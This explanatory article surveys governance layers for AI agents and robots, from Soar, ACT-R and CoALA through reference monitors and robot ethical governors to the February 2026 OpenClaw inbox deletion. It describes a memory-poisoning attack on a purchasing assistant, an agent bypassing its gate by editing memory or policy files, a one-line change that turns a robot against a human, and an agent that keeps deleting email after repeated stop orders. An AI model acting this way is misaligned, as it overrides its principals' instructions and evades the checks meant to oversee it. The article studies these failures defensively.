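# Governance layers for cognitive architectures: constraining what agents may store and act upon

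## What a governance layer is and where it attaches to an agent

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out. Many current agents use a large language model, a system trained to continue text, to choose their actions. They connect the model to tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a payment service. Some also have persistent memory, which is information the agent stores in one session and can use in later ones.

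A governance layer is software around such an agent that checks its memory operations and actions against rules, without changing the agent's core components. Each rule is called a policy, and its author may write it in program code or ordinary language. The layer serves the agent's principals, the people or organisations that the agent acts for and takes instructions from. A company might want one to stop its purchasing software from paying strangers, and a clinic might want one to keep a patient's details out of other patients' conversations.

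How much a governance layer can control depends on where it attaches, and the agent's parts determine where it can attach. The names for those parts come from research on cognitive architectures and predate language models.

### Memory and choice in Soar and ACT-R

A cognitive architecture is the fixed design of an agent: its kinds of memory, its possible actions and the cycle by which it chooses among them. Soar and ACT-R are two long-lived examples. Researchers built ACT-R mainly to model human behaviour and Soar mainly to develop general-purpose agents, but Laird (2022) finds in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* that the two have much the same design. Learning can change what the memories contain, but not the modules or the connections between them.

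Working memory holds the current situation: what the agent perceives, its goals, and whatever it has just concluded. Procedural memory holds knowledge about how to act as if-then rules. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's *Human Problem Solving* (1972) uses a thermostat as an example: if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off, turn on the furnace. Declarative memory holds long-term facts and experiences. ACT-R keeps these in a single store, while Soar divides them between semantic memory, which holds facts without the context in which the agent learned them, and episodic memory, which holds snapshots of working memory in the order they occurred. Soar records episodes automatically but adds a fact to semantic memory only when the agent deliberately stores it.

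*Score* (2023), a paper on a rule engine, divides Soar's decision cycle into input, elaboration, decision, application and output. New perceptions arrive in working memory. All rules whose conditions match then fire in parallel; some add conclusions, while others propose or rank operators, Soar's term for the actions open to it. Soar selects one operator, applies it through further rules, and sends out any motor command. If no operator is available or several tie, Soar reaches an impasse and opens a subgoal, in which it runs the same cycle to work out the choice. ACT-R has a simpler cycle, which fires a single rule chosen by how well it matches working memory and by its utility, a number that ACT-R learns from past rewards. In models of human behaviour, each ACT-R cycle takes about 50 milliseconds.

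A fact in long-term memory doesn't affect what an agent does until it is copied into working memory. The agent first places a cue in working memory. The architecture then finds the best match, weighted by how recently and how often the agent has used each item, and copies it into working memory. Because retrieval is already a separate operation, an outside program can check it.

Laird also describes a "wall" between an agent's data and its metadata, the architecture's own records about those data, such as how often the agent has used an item or which rule produced it. The agent's rules can neither read metadata nor change them directly. A governance layer needs a similar wall around its labels, at least against changes, because a label that the agent can rewrite gives no protection. But the metadata in Soar and ACT-R don't record permission. Utility measures how well an action has worked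 before, whether or not anyone allowed it. The records of how an item came about leave out anything that arrived through perception, so a false sentence from a web page would have no such record. With few exceptions, the architecture handles data by their form rather than their meaning, so it accepts a well-formed false statement as easily as a true one.

### How CoALA carried these parts over to language models

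Classical architectures worked only in domains that someone could describe in logical predicates, and they needed many rules written in advance. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposed keeping the classical structure and putting a language model at its centre. Its framework, CoALA, has become a common vocabulary for describing language-model agents. *NL2GenSym* (2025) instead uses language models to write rules for Soar, a classical architecture.

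A language model on its own keeps nothing from one call to the next. CoALA's working memory is a data structure outside the model that persists between calls. The agent's code builds each prompt from part of it and writes the model's parsed output back into it. Episodic memory stores experience from earlier cycles, and semantic memory stores knowledge about the world and about the agent. Procedural memory consists of the model's weights and the agent's code.

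CoALA classifies actions as internal or external. Internal actions operate only on memory. They are reasoning, in which the model reads working memory and writes new text to it; retrieval, which copies items from long-term memory into working memory; and learning, which writes to long-term memory. External actions, which Sumers and colleagues call "grounding", interact with the outside world, such as by moving a robot, talking to a person or calling a web service. In each cycle, the agent first plans, using reasoning and retrieval to propose, evaluate and select an action, and then executes it. The selected action may be external or a write to long-term memory. Saving a memory is therefore an action the agent takes, like sending a payment, and might also need permission.

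Existing agents use different parts of this scheme. ReAct alternates reasoning with external actions and has no semantic or episodic memory. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves working code in a library of skills for later use. Sumers and colleagues regard learning by writing new code as significantly riskier than storing facts or experiences, because the code can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions.

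These parts can take some work to find in a real product. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) points out that a component labelled "memory" may be a checkpoint, an event log, a searchable store, the active context or a library of executable skills. Whoever installs a governance layer has to locate all of them. The line between memory and the outside world can also be unclear. Sumers and colleagues suggest drawing it according to whether the agent controls the content. Live Wikipedia belongs to the environment because strangers can edit it, while an offline copy that only the agent may write to counts as internal memory.

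### Why a clean prompt is not enough

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with persistent state, argues that designers cannot reason about one session at a time once an agent carries records forward. Something harmful may already be in the store when a session begins, and no filter on the current prompt will remove it. If an agent instead discards everything at the end of each task, past sessions cannot cause trouble, so its designer only has to check that the current prompt contains nothing harmful and that the agent is authorised to make its current tool calls.

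A company might give a language-model purchasing assistant a browser, a memory store and access to its payment service. An employee asks the assistant to compare prices for packaging. One supplier's web page falsely states that the company has approved the supplier for payments, and the assistant stores this claim with the prices. Six weeks later, another employee forwards an invoice from that supplier and asks the assistant to pay it. The assistant retrieves a note from its memory that the supplier is approved, and prepares the transfer. Nothing in the second session looks wrong, because the employee is genuine, the request is ordinary and the assistant is allowed to use the payment tool.

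This is a case of memory poisoning, which means getting false or unauthorised content stored so that it influences the agent later. It need not take much skill. Sumers and colleagues suggest that a hypothetical shop assistant could summarise each interaction before storing it, which is a sensible way to store less. But a summary can easily shorten "the supplier's page states that we approved the supplier" to "we approved the supplier", leaving out the source that would have made a careful reader question the claim.

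Ding and colleagues propose six questions to ask of any stored item. The right-hand column applies them to the purchasing assistant's note.

| Question | What it asks | The note about the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | What permits this item to influence an action? | Nothing does: a supplier cannot approve itself for payment |
| Scope | Which user, task, tool, group or period may use it? | At most the price comparison |
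| Mutability | Can someone revise, replace, expire or lock it? | It should give way to any decision by the finance department |
| Provenance | Which source, time and transformations produced it? | A page under the supplier's control, then a summary by the model |
| Recoverability | Can someone roll back what followed from it, including decisions? | The note, easily; a completed transfer, perhaps not |
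| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or an executable commitment? | Evidence of what the supplier asserts, which the assistant treats as policy |

Formally, they write a stored item as a record ⟨*v*, *a*, *c*, *m*, *p*, *r*, *k*, *τ*⟩, where *v* is the content, *a* its authority, *c* its scope, *m* its mutability class, *p* its provenance chain, *r* its recoverability handle, *k* its actionability type and *τ* a logical timestamp. By their account, the typical agent log records the surface text but not its source, the time or how far to trust it.

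The questions depend on one another. Provenance often supplies the evidence for authority, and scope limits that authority. Actionability determines how strict the other requirements must be. A poisoned skill is worse than a poisoned fact because invoking the skill has direct consequences in the world. The older architectures offer only a partial model of authority, since ACT-R's utility ranks actions without permitting or forbidding any of them. Ding and colleagues instead draw on access control in computer security, where the grantor gives a right explicitly and can revoke it. They note that the literature they reviewed addresses authority the least of these questions.

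They consider the objection that much of this is unnecessary, since plenty of agent state is disposable and a single trusted user may gain little from fine-grained permissions. They respond by applying the requirement only where an agent retains state and that state has consequences. That seems right, and it exempts many records. A remembered preference for metric units hardly needs a provenance chain, while a note that can release money does need one.

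Their complaint about CoALA is harder to accept as it stands, because CoALA does have coarse limits on its modules. Sumers and colleagues tell designers to define read and write access for each module. Their shop assistant may read and write episodic memory but may only read the inventory and its own code. Ding and colleagues argue that Soar and ACT-R kept their kinds of memory apart by construction, whereas CoALA names the modules without setting limits between them. They say nothing determines which module may license an action or stops one from corrupting another. In a language agent, a fact, an episode and a skill are often pieces of text that differ only by a tag. A designer sets CoALA's limits once for a whole module, and the framework supplies no mechanism to enforce them while the agent runs.

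If the purchasing assistant's semantic memory is read-only, the assistant can't file the supplier's claim among the company's facts. It can still store the claim as an episode, in a module it is allowed to write to, and retrieve it six weeks later as one more line of text in the prompt. Preventing this requires a limit on the individual record and on how the assistant uses it.

### The reference monitor, and who decides

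Computer security settled on a standard for enforcing such limits more than fifty years ago. The United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, including some who would write their own programs. The expert panel behind *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) assumed that one of these programmers might be hostile. To contain that person, the panel proposed the reference monitor, a checker that every attempt to use a program, a file or a device must pass through.

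The monitor works from a table. Each row stands for a subject, such as a user or a running program, and each column for an object, such as a file. The cell *M*[*s*, *o*] lists what subject *s* may do to object *o*: read it, write to it, execute it. A request to perform operation *x* goes through only if *x* appears in that cell. For the piece of hardware and software that does the checking, Anderson sets three requirements:

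- it must be tamper-proof, because a checker that its subjects can alter offers no security;
- the system must invoke it every time, and any program exempt from checking becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard;
- it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, or nobody can know that it works.

Anderson showed how an existing system fails them. On one Honeywell computer, a hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs read and wrote data by calling the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off. Treating the operating system itself as the checker would not help, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

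Agents can easily reproduce this failure. Suppose a layer checks every call to the purchasing assistant's "save memory" function, but the assistant can also open a command line and edit the file where its memories are stored. The layer then misses any changes made through the command line. If the policy file is in the same folder, the assistant can edit that too, so the layer is not tamper-proof either.

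*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) uses separate components to define what is permitted and to enforce it. An authorisation mechanism represents the access each user is allowed, and the reference validation mechanism holds every running program to those limits. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* makes the same division between a protection system that defines the rules and a reference monitor that enforces them.

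Separating decision from enforcement has a practical benefit for agents, because the enforcer can meet Anderson's requirements even when the decider does not. The decider may be a table, a program, a second language model reading a policy in plain English, or a person, and some of these are large and fallible. The enforcer can still be a few lines of code that hold a tool call until a verdict arrives, though it will carry out bad verdicts as reliably as good ones. The agent's own model should do neither job, because its output counts only as a proposal. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) draws the same line across the whole system, with a probabilistic plane for what the model can compute and a deterministic plane for what it should. The paper is a conceptual survey without experiments, so it shows that designers want this separation but not how well it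 works in practice.

Anderson's report also warns that unless designers build security into a system from the start, "there is little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit". A governance layer added to a finished agent is a retrofit almost by definition. The report allows an exception for a secure query system, which one could install on an existing machine if the checker covered every reference to the database and users could only run queries, not write programs. A hidden flaw in the underlying software would remain a risk. By that reasoning, an agent with a short, fixed list of tools is a fair candidate for an external layer, but an agent with a command line is like a user who can write programs, which Anderson thought existing systems could not contain.

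The classical monitor has a further limit, which matters more for memory than for files. The table gives the purchasing assistant permission to write to its own memory, so the monitor would let it store the supplier's claim. Anderson's concept governs who may perform which operation on which object, and assumes that users' identities are already established. It doesn't record where a sentence came from or what the sentence may later justify. A governance layer for an agent with persistent memory has to add both.

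### Four places to intercept

In CoALA's terms, a layer can check and record learning, retrieval and external action, but not reasoning, because reasoning takes place inside the model and its working context, which the layer does not modify. If the purchasing assistant read the supplier's page and paid an invoice in the same session, the false claim would never pass through long-term memory, so only a check on the payment could catch it.

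The first place a governance layer attaches is at writing, where a write gate admits, labels or refuses each candidate memory before it reaches the store. When the assistant proposes to save the supplier's claim, the gate could refuse it, or save it with a label recording that it came from the supplier's own web page, is for use in price comparison and has no authority over payments. Refusal is cruder, because the prices on that page come from the same untrusted source, and an assistant that isn't allowed to remember anything from the web would be of little use for comparing them. Summaries also need to pass through the gate, including those an agent makes to free space in its context (compaction), because each one is a new record that may have lost the label on the original.

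A check on reading runs six weeks later, when the request to pay the invoice triggers a search of the store. By now the layer has information that no write gate could have had, namely what the assistant will use the memory for. It can withhold a record that carries no authority over payments, or pass it on with its source shown. But if nobody recorded the source when the assistant stored the note, the check can examine only the note's text, which looks fine.

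The action gate sits between the selection of an action and its execution. It can allow the action, change it, refuse it, or escalate, which means pausing to ask a person for a decision. Here it receives a request to transfer money to an account and checks the payee against the finance department's list of approved suppliers, which the assistant cannot edit. The supplier is not on the list, so the gate stops the payment. This check works regardless of how the assistant formed its belief, which makes it the strongest in this example. But it depends on the company keeping an independent list, and for many actions no such list exists. The false note also stays in memory after the refusal, and the assistant may still repeat it to a colleague who asks which suppliers the company has approved.

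Recording runs alongside the other three. An audit log is a record of operations and decisions that lets others reconstruct and check them later. The purchasing assistant's log would have entries for the saved claim, its retrieval and the attempted payment. The log prevents nothing by itself, and its value depends on the links between entries. Ding and colleagues want every action to carry a handle back to the stored records that justified it. With such handles, the finance department can trace the blocked payment to the saved claim and the web page behind it, then list every other decision in which the assistant relied on that claim.

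## Ethical layers on robots

Roboticists built action gates years before anyone ran agents on language models. The gate is usually a separate module, called an ethical governor or an ethical layer. According to the survey *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018), researchers generally credit the first implementation to Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which designed it for autonomous weapons.

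### Arkin's governor

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a governor module placed between a military robot's control software and its actuators. When the control software proposes lethal force, the governor tests the proposal against a set of constraints, which are either prohibitions or obligations. Each constraint contains a logical expression for the machine, an explanation in English for the operator, and a flag that makes the constraint active or inactive.

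In one simulated mission, an unmanned aircraft finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where it has permission to attack. For the demonstration, the researchers had set the control software to attack every enemy target it identified, so it proposes an attack. The governor then takes these steps:

1. An evidence generator turns sensor readings and mission data into logical statements. Here they include that the aircraft has identified the target, that the target is inside the permitted zone, and that it is close to a cultural landmark.
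2. Another component fetches the active constraints from two stores. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, and short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for this mission.
3. A logic interpreter tests the prohibitions. One of them forbids an attack if the aircraft has identified the target and the target is near a cultural landmark. Both conditions are true, so the attack is forbidden.
4. The interpreter sends a suppression message to the "lethality permitter", the gateway to the actuators. The aircraft resumes its mission, and the governor reports which constraint blocked the attack so that the planning software or a human commander can choose something else.

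Even when an attack violates no prohibition, the governor suppresses it unless at least one obligation requires it. If the attack passes both tests, the governor can change how it is carried out by searching for a combination of weapon and release position likely to destroy the target with acceptable collateral damage. In a second scenario, an enemy convoy stands between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor finds a position from which a bomb would spare both buildings, though it might kill the people in the taxi.

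The interpreter makes decisions, and a separate component, the permitter, enforces them. But the interpreter's decisions are only as reliable as the statements it receives. Arkin and colleagues call it a major assumption that a robot will be able to tell targets apart accurately "despite the fog of war". Dennis and Fisher point out that the case studies supplied the necessary information in advance. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) doubts that any known governor could judge whether the harm from an attack is proportionate to its objective. The prototype's figures for weapons and acceptable damage were hypothetical.

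It is unclear whether anyone adopted the governor for weapons. Arkin told the journalist Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the US Defense Department intended to use it. His laboratory later adapted the design to healthcare, where a governor monitors a caregiver and a patient with Parkinson's disease, and intervenes when it detects cues such as raised voices.

### Simulating the consequences

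The cemetery rule tests a fact about the present, but a robot meant to protect people also has to predict what will happen to them if it does nothing. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a robot a "consequence engine", which simulates each action the robot could take and predicts the result for everyone nearby. The engine runs alongside the robot's controller, which can operate without it.

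In the worked example, a robot and a human are near a hole in the ground. The engine rates danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), and a slow collision is rated 4.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the human |
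| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |

An if-then rule is then applied to the scores. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule allows the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it allows the action least dangerous for the human. Here the human's scores differ, so the robot moves ahead right despite the collision, although two other actions would have kept it out of danger.

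Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. A second e-puck, which could avoid obstacles but not detect the hole, played the human. Twice a second, the engine simulated about 30 possible destinations for the first robot, looking ten seconds ahead. Because there were so many options, the researchers scored each destination numerically. Scores were higher for destinations near the robot's goal and, when the "human" was in danger, for those that would bring the robot closer to the "human".

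On its own, the robot avoided the hole every time. When one "human" headed for the hole, the robot moved into its path and diverted it in every run. The researchers then added a second "human", equally far from the hole. The robot saved at least one in about 58 percent of 33 runs and both in 9 percent. In the run they describe in detail, the engine favoured neither, and the robot tried to reach both but saved nobody. They attribute the successes to noise, since small differences in starting time and position sometimes made one "human" appear to be in danger first.

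These were easy conditions for prediction. Overhead cameras tracked the robots, the researchers had programmed the map in advance, and the simulation ran on a laptop connected by Wi-Fi because the e-puck's own computer was too weak to run it. The robot could not have responded to a change that was missing from the map.

### What a proof could cover

Thirty-three runs cannot show what a layer will do in every case. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) used model checking, in which one program explores every possible execution of another and tests whether a stated property always holds. Their tool handled Java programs, so they rewrote the engine to work with it. They also replaced the weighted score with a strict order of priority, because a score with poorly chosen weights can let a large benefit to the robot outweigh a harm to a human.

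The new engine starts with the set *A* of available actions and filters it for one type of actor at a time, humans before robots. For actor type *h*, it keeps

{ *a* ∈ *A* : *S*ₕ(*a*) ≤ *S*ₕ(*a*′) for every *a*′ ∈ *A* }

where *S*ₕ(*a*) is the total severity of the predicted outcomes for actors of that type if the robot takes action *a*. Only actions that are equally good for humans reach the filter for robots.

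The researchers first checked the engine in a simplified world, a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each of two humans had a 50 percent chance of stepping towards the hole. They proved that the robot always reached its goal, but they could not prove that no human ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human. They did prove that if the robot believed a human was in danger and had a safe path to that human, the human did not fall in. One human still fell in with a probability of about 72 percent, because the robot's first move always took it to the far corner.

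They then tested the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions and used the model checker to assign them every possible combination of four outcomes: a human or the robot falling into the hole, and a human or the robot colliding with something. The engine never selected an action that would leave a human in the hole unless every other action would do so too. This proves that the engine ranks its predictions in the intended order. The proof assumes that the predictions are correct and that somebody has already chosen the right priorities. The engine also looks only one action ahead, so it could choose a harmless action that leaves the robot with only harmful options afterwards.

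The proof also applies to the Java version, not the program that drove the e-pucks, and it holds only until someone edits the code.

### One changed line

Winfield's next collaboration, *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), examined what such an edit could do. It starts from the shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups and the player bets on which. In the paper's version, the player has a robot assistant that can see through the cups. The experiment used two Nao robots, humanoids 60 centimetres tall, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres, with two marked positions on the floor as the cups. One robot stood in for the human and walked towards a position without knowing which was correct. The other, the assistant, knew the answer and had an ethical layer.

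About once a second, the layer evaluated five actions, which were going to the left or right position, pointing to either one, and doing nothing. It inferred the human's target from the direction of walking and extrapolated both robots' paths. If the robots would come within half a metre of each other, it predicted that both would stop. It also assumed that the human would go wherever the assistant pointed.

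For each action *n*, the layer then calculated how desirable the result would be for each party *j*, the human (*h*) or the assistant (*e*):

*q*ₙ,ⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d*ₙ,ⱼ − 0.25)))

Here *d*ₙ,ⱼ is the party's final distance in metres from the wrong position. The formula gives about 0.08 for a party standing on the wrong position and more than 0.99 for one standing a metre away. Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the next line of code, which combined these values into a single number *q*ₙ. The layer enforced the action with the highest *q*ₙ, provided the best and worst actions differed by more than 0.2.

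| Version | The line | Human starts towards the correct position | Human starts towards the wrong position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | *q*ₙ = *q*ₙ,ₕ | Assistant does nothing; human wins | Assistant points to the correct position; human switches and wins |
| Competitive | *q*ₙ = *q*ₙ,ₑ | Assistant goes there itself and blocks the human | Assistant goes to the correct position; human loses |
| Aggressive | *q*ₙ = −*q*ₙ,ₕ | Assistant points to the wrong position; human switches and loses | Assistant does nothing; human loses |

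The aggressive version gains nothing for itself and never goes to the correct position. It needs the same predictions as the ethical version, including that the human will trust its advice, and adding a minus sign is enough to turn those predictions against the human.

The experiment is a demonstration with three replications of each condition, and its "human" was a robot programmed to follow directions, so it gives no evidence about how often real people would fall for the trick. The main claim doesn't depend on that. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018), the later, peer-reviewed version, calls the result "hardly surprising" because helping and harming require the same knowledge. Nallur similarly argues that a typo that left the code valid could reverse the priorities of another of Vanderelst and Winfield's robots, which followed a version of Isaac Asimov's laws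 of robotics.

How much harm an inverted layer can do depends on its powers. The assistant in the shell game started with no goal of its own and would have stood still without the layer, so the layer produced all of its aggressive behaviour. A gate that can only allow or refuse actions is less dangerous when inverted. If the purchasing assistant's payment check began to approve exactly the suppliers missing from the finance department's list, it could let through a bad payment the assistant proposed, but it couldn't initiate one. Protective robots often need a layer that can initiate actions, because refusing actions can't help a person who is already walking towards a hole.

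### Who may edit the layer

A layer that is easy to add to a finished robot is also easy to replace, so its design must specify who may change it. Anderson's 1972 report called for a checker small enough to verify completely, but Vanderelst and Winfield point out that an ethical layer puts control of a robot's conduct in a few rules, which gives an attacker a convenient target. A small layer therefore needs strong protection against tampering. Rerunning a proof like the one by Dennis and colleagues after each change would expose an inverted priority, but only if the person making the change could not also skip or alter the check.

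They describe three ways in which a robot's ethics could go wrong. A manufacturer might program a robot to misbehave subtly for profit. They see no technical remedy for this and rely on fear of exposure and pressure from standards to discourage it. A user or support engineer might choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose, which they would prevent by offering no adjustable settings. They consider hacking the most serious danger, since someone could alter the ethics of a whole fleet of driverless cars. Encryption or a check with a secure server would help, but not against attackers prepared to steal the keys.

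Fixing the rules permanently has a drawback that they do not discuss. If nobody can edit a layer, its owner can't correct a mistake in it or adapt it to a new task. As a compromise, Arkin's governor lets commanders change the rules for each mission but requires permission from two key holders to change the laws of war in long-term memory. Similarly, a company might let a manager adjust a purchasing limit but require two directors to change the ban on paying unapproved suppliers.

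The designer also has to decide what happens when the layer fails its own security check. In the 2016 version of the paper, a failed check disables the robot, while in the 2018 version it disables the ethical rules and the robot carries on without them. Stopping is the obvious choice for a payment, which can wait, but a sudden stop could be the more dangerous option for a car on a motorway. However, if the robot carries on, an attacker can remove the layer's protection by making the check fail.

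The paper's conclusion became more sceptical between its two versions. The 2016 version still advocated ethical robots, but argued that preventing misuse was beyond the scope of engineering and required governance backed by legislation. That August, Winfield wrote in Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* (2016) that the benefits far outweighed the risks. The 2018 version expressed "serious doubts" about building ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all, even with strong governance. Winfield said in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) that he had changed his mind.

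One reply is that robots without an ethical layer can also malfunction or be hacked, and that a layer might catch some of those failures. Vanderelst and Winfield accept that these robots are vulnerable too, but argue that they are much harder to turn into weapons than robots with an ethical layer. Their argument is untested but plausible for a layer that can start actions as well as stop them, and weaker for a layer that can only refuse actions.

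### A governor that learns its judgements

The designs so far use rules that people wrote. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, replace most of them with a trained classifier. Their governor for a robot arm reads a description of the next task in ordinary language, the form in which a language-model agent driving a robot might also state it. DistilBERT, a small language model that they trained on descriptions of morally acceptable and unacceptable actions, estimates the probability that the task is unsafe. The governor converts this into a risk score:

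*R* = 0.6 *p*(unsafe) + 0.2 (1 − max *p*) + 0.2 Var(*p*)

The second term measures the classifier's uncertainty, and the third measures how far apart its probabilities are. If *R* is below a threshold, the arm performs the task. Otherwise it moves to a safe pose.

Because the classifier has only two classes, *R* always rises with *p*(unsafe). The formula's two extra terms therefore never change how tasks rank by risk, and any threshold on *R* is equivalent to some threshold on *p*(unsafe) alone.

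The classifier was correct about 73 percent of the time. It missed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable descriptions, about a third, and wrongly flagged 324 acceptable ones. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut describe these results as consistent with a "conservative supervisory safety filter", but a conservative filter would make more false alarms than misses, and this one made fewer. During training, its error on the training examples fell almost to zero while its error on the validation examples roughly tripled, a sign that it was memorising.

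They also report that simulated arm tasks that could cause physical harm consistently received high scores and triggered the safe pose. These tests used written task descriptions and no physical robot. Unlike the consequence engine, the governor has no model of where people are standing, so "move the box to the table" gets the same score whether or not someone's hand is in the way. A learned classifier can assess descriptions that no rule-writer anticipated, but nobody can read its priorities from its code the way they can from *q*ₙ = *q*ₙ,ₕ. The final comparison with the threshold is still a single line, and reversing it would make the arm carry out exactly the tasks that the classifier classifies as unsafe.

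## A rule kept in the agent's own memory: the inbox deletion of February 2026

The ethical layers on robots kept their rules in a separate module, but many people who use language-model agents type their rules into the conversation and rely on the model to remember and obey them. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported that an agent she had instructed this way deleted email from her inbox.

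### What Yue reported

The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant released in November 2025. Krebs on Security (2026) describes it as software that runs on the user's own computer, connects to chat apps such as WhatsApp, and is most useful when it has complete access to the user's accounts and files. Yue ran it on a Mac mini and messaged it from her phone.

For weeks, Yue had tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it suggested messages to remove and waited for her decision. She then used it on her real inbox. According to her posts, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced, she told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting messages. Her screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then writing "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept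 running terminal commands. One, labelled "Nuclear option", was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. Yue ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes.

Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes the researcher Kate Crawford telling a conference that the agent had deleted the "entire inbox". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) uses only the words "attempted to delete".

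Yue said that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, the replacement of older parts of an agent's working context with a summary, and that her instruction was lost in the process. This is plausible but remains an inference. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, a digest of TechCrunch's report, describes it as something she "believes". Confirming it would require the summary that the agent worked from, and her screenshot shows only the chat. Yue left room for another cause. When someone on X suggested that the agent also had standing instructions to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find beforehand but might have missed something: "that's the part I haven't figured out yet".

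A lost instruction also does not explain why the agent kept deleting emails despite her orders to stop. Commenters cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* told her that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop". If they are right, her longer messages may have failed to trigger it. It is also unclear whether the model received those messages while it was busy.

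The agent admitted violating her instructions after she asked it to account for the deletions, so the admission is weak evidence about what its context contained earlier. It also wrote a rule into its memory file requiring it to get explicit approval before acting.

### How a summary loses a prohibition

With each call to the model, the program around it resends the conversation, along with everything the agent's tools have returned. The model can read only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, a limit called its context window. An agent that reads hundreds of emails soon approaches it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, set out what happens next:

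1. The program tracks the length ℓ(*H*) of the history *H*.
2. When ℓ(*H*) ≥ *αL*, where *L* is the limit and *α* a chosen fraction such as 0.8, the program sends the history to a compactor. This is usually a language model with a prompt asking for a summary.
3. The compactor returns a much shorter text, *C*(*H*).
4. The program puts *C*(*H*) in place of *H*, and the agent carries on from there.

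In their tests on histories of about 100,000 tokens, the compacted text was on average 182 times shorter than the original. Its length barely depended on the input, so each detail in a longer history gets less room.

The details that survive compaction depend on what the compactor is meant to preserve. Under Anthropic's standard prompt, the summary should include anything that would help the agent make progress, including the current state, next steps and lessons learned. For Yue's inbox, a summary could meet that standard by listing the messages already reviewed and giving "go through the rest" as the next step, even if it left out her condition. Wang and colleagues call such a condition a side constraint, meaning that removing it leaves the goal intact and changes only which ways of pursuing it are acceptable. Omitting a prohibition from the summary doesn't interrupt the agent's work, whereas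 omitting a fact the agent needs may leave it stuck and force it to look the fact up again.

This also shows why Yue could learn so little from weeks of success on the toy inbox. If that inbox never filled the context window, her instruction stayed there word for word, and the test never created the condition in which the failure occurs. VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, a user guide, classes her instruction as "never stored" because it existed only in the conversation and not in any of the files where OpenClaw keeps lasting notes.

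### Rerunning the inbox task

Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction could cause such deletions in a similar situation. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a mailbox of 460 emails totalling about 157,000 tokens. They asked it to review the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent had a tool for deleting email, and only the instruction prevented it from doing so. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the program compacted it with the prompt that OpenClaw uses. A scripted user then sent messages such as "Keep going", none of which authorised a deletion.

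The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted email in 30 of 100 sessions. In one of them, the summary had changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten. OpenClaw's prompt has a section reserved for constraints and preferences, yet the instruction survived in the summaries for only 25 sessions. The agent deleted email in 2 of those 25 sessions (8 percent) and in 28 of the 75 sessions without the instruction (37 percent).

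These figures are less precise than a sample of a hundred sessions suggests, because the sessions branched from only 20 runs, each continued with five different phrases. The 25 sessions in which the instruction survived came from five summaries. The experiment also had no group that continued without compaction. The agent was still partway through the inbox before compaction, and it might have become more willing to delete as the job neared its end even without compaction.

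The third condition gives better evidence. The researchers resumed from the same summaries and mailboxes, but repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so the missing instruction mattered, but restoring it did not prevent every deletion. In one failure, the agent itself wrote a statement resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time, eventually removing eight messages.

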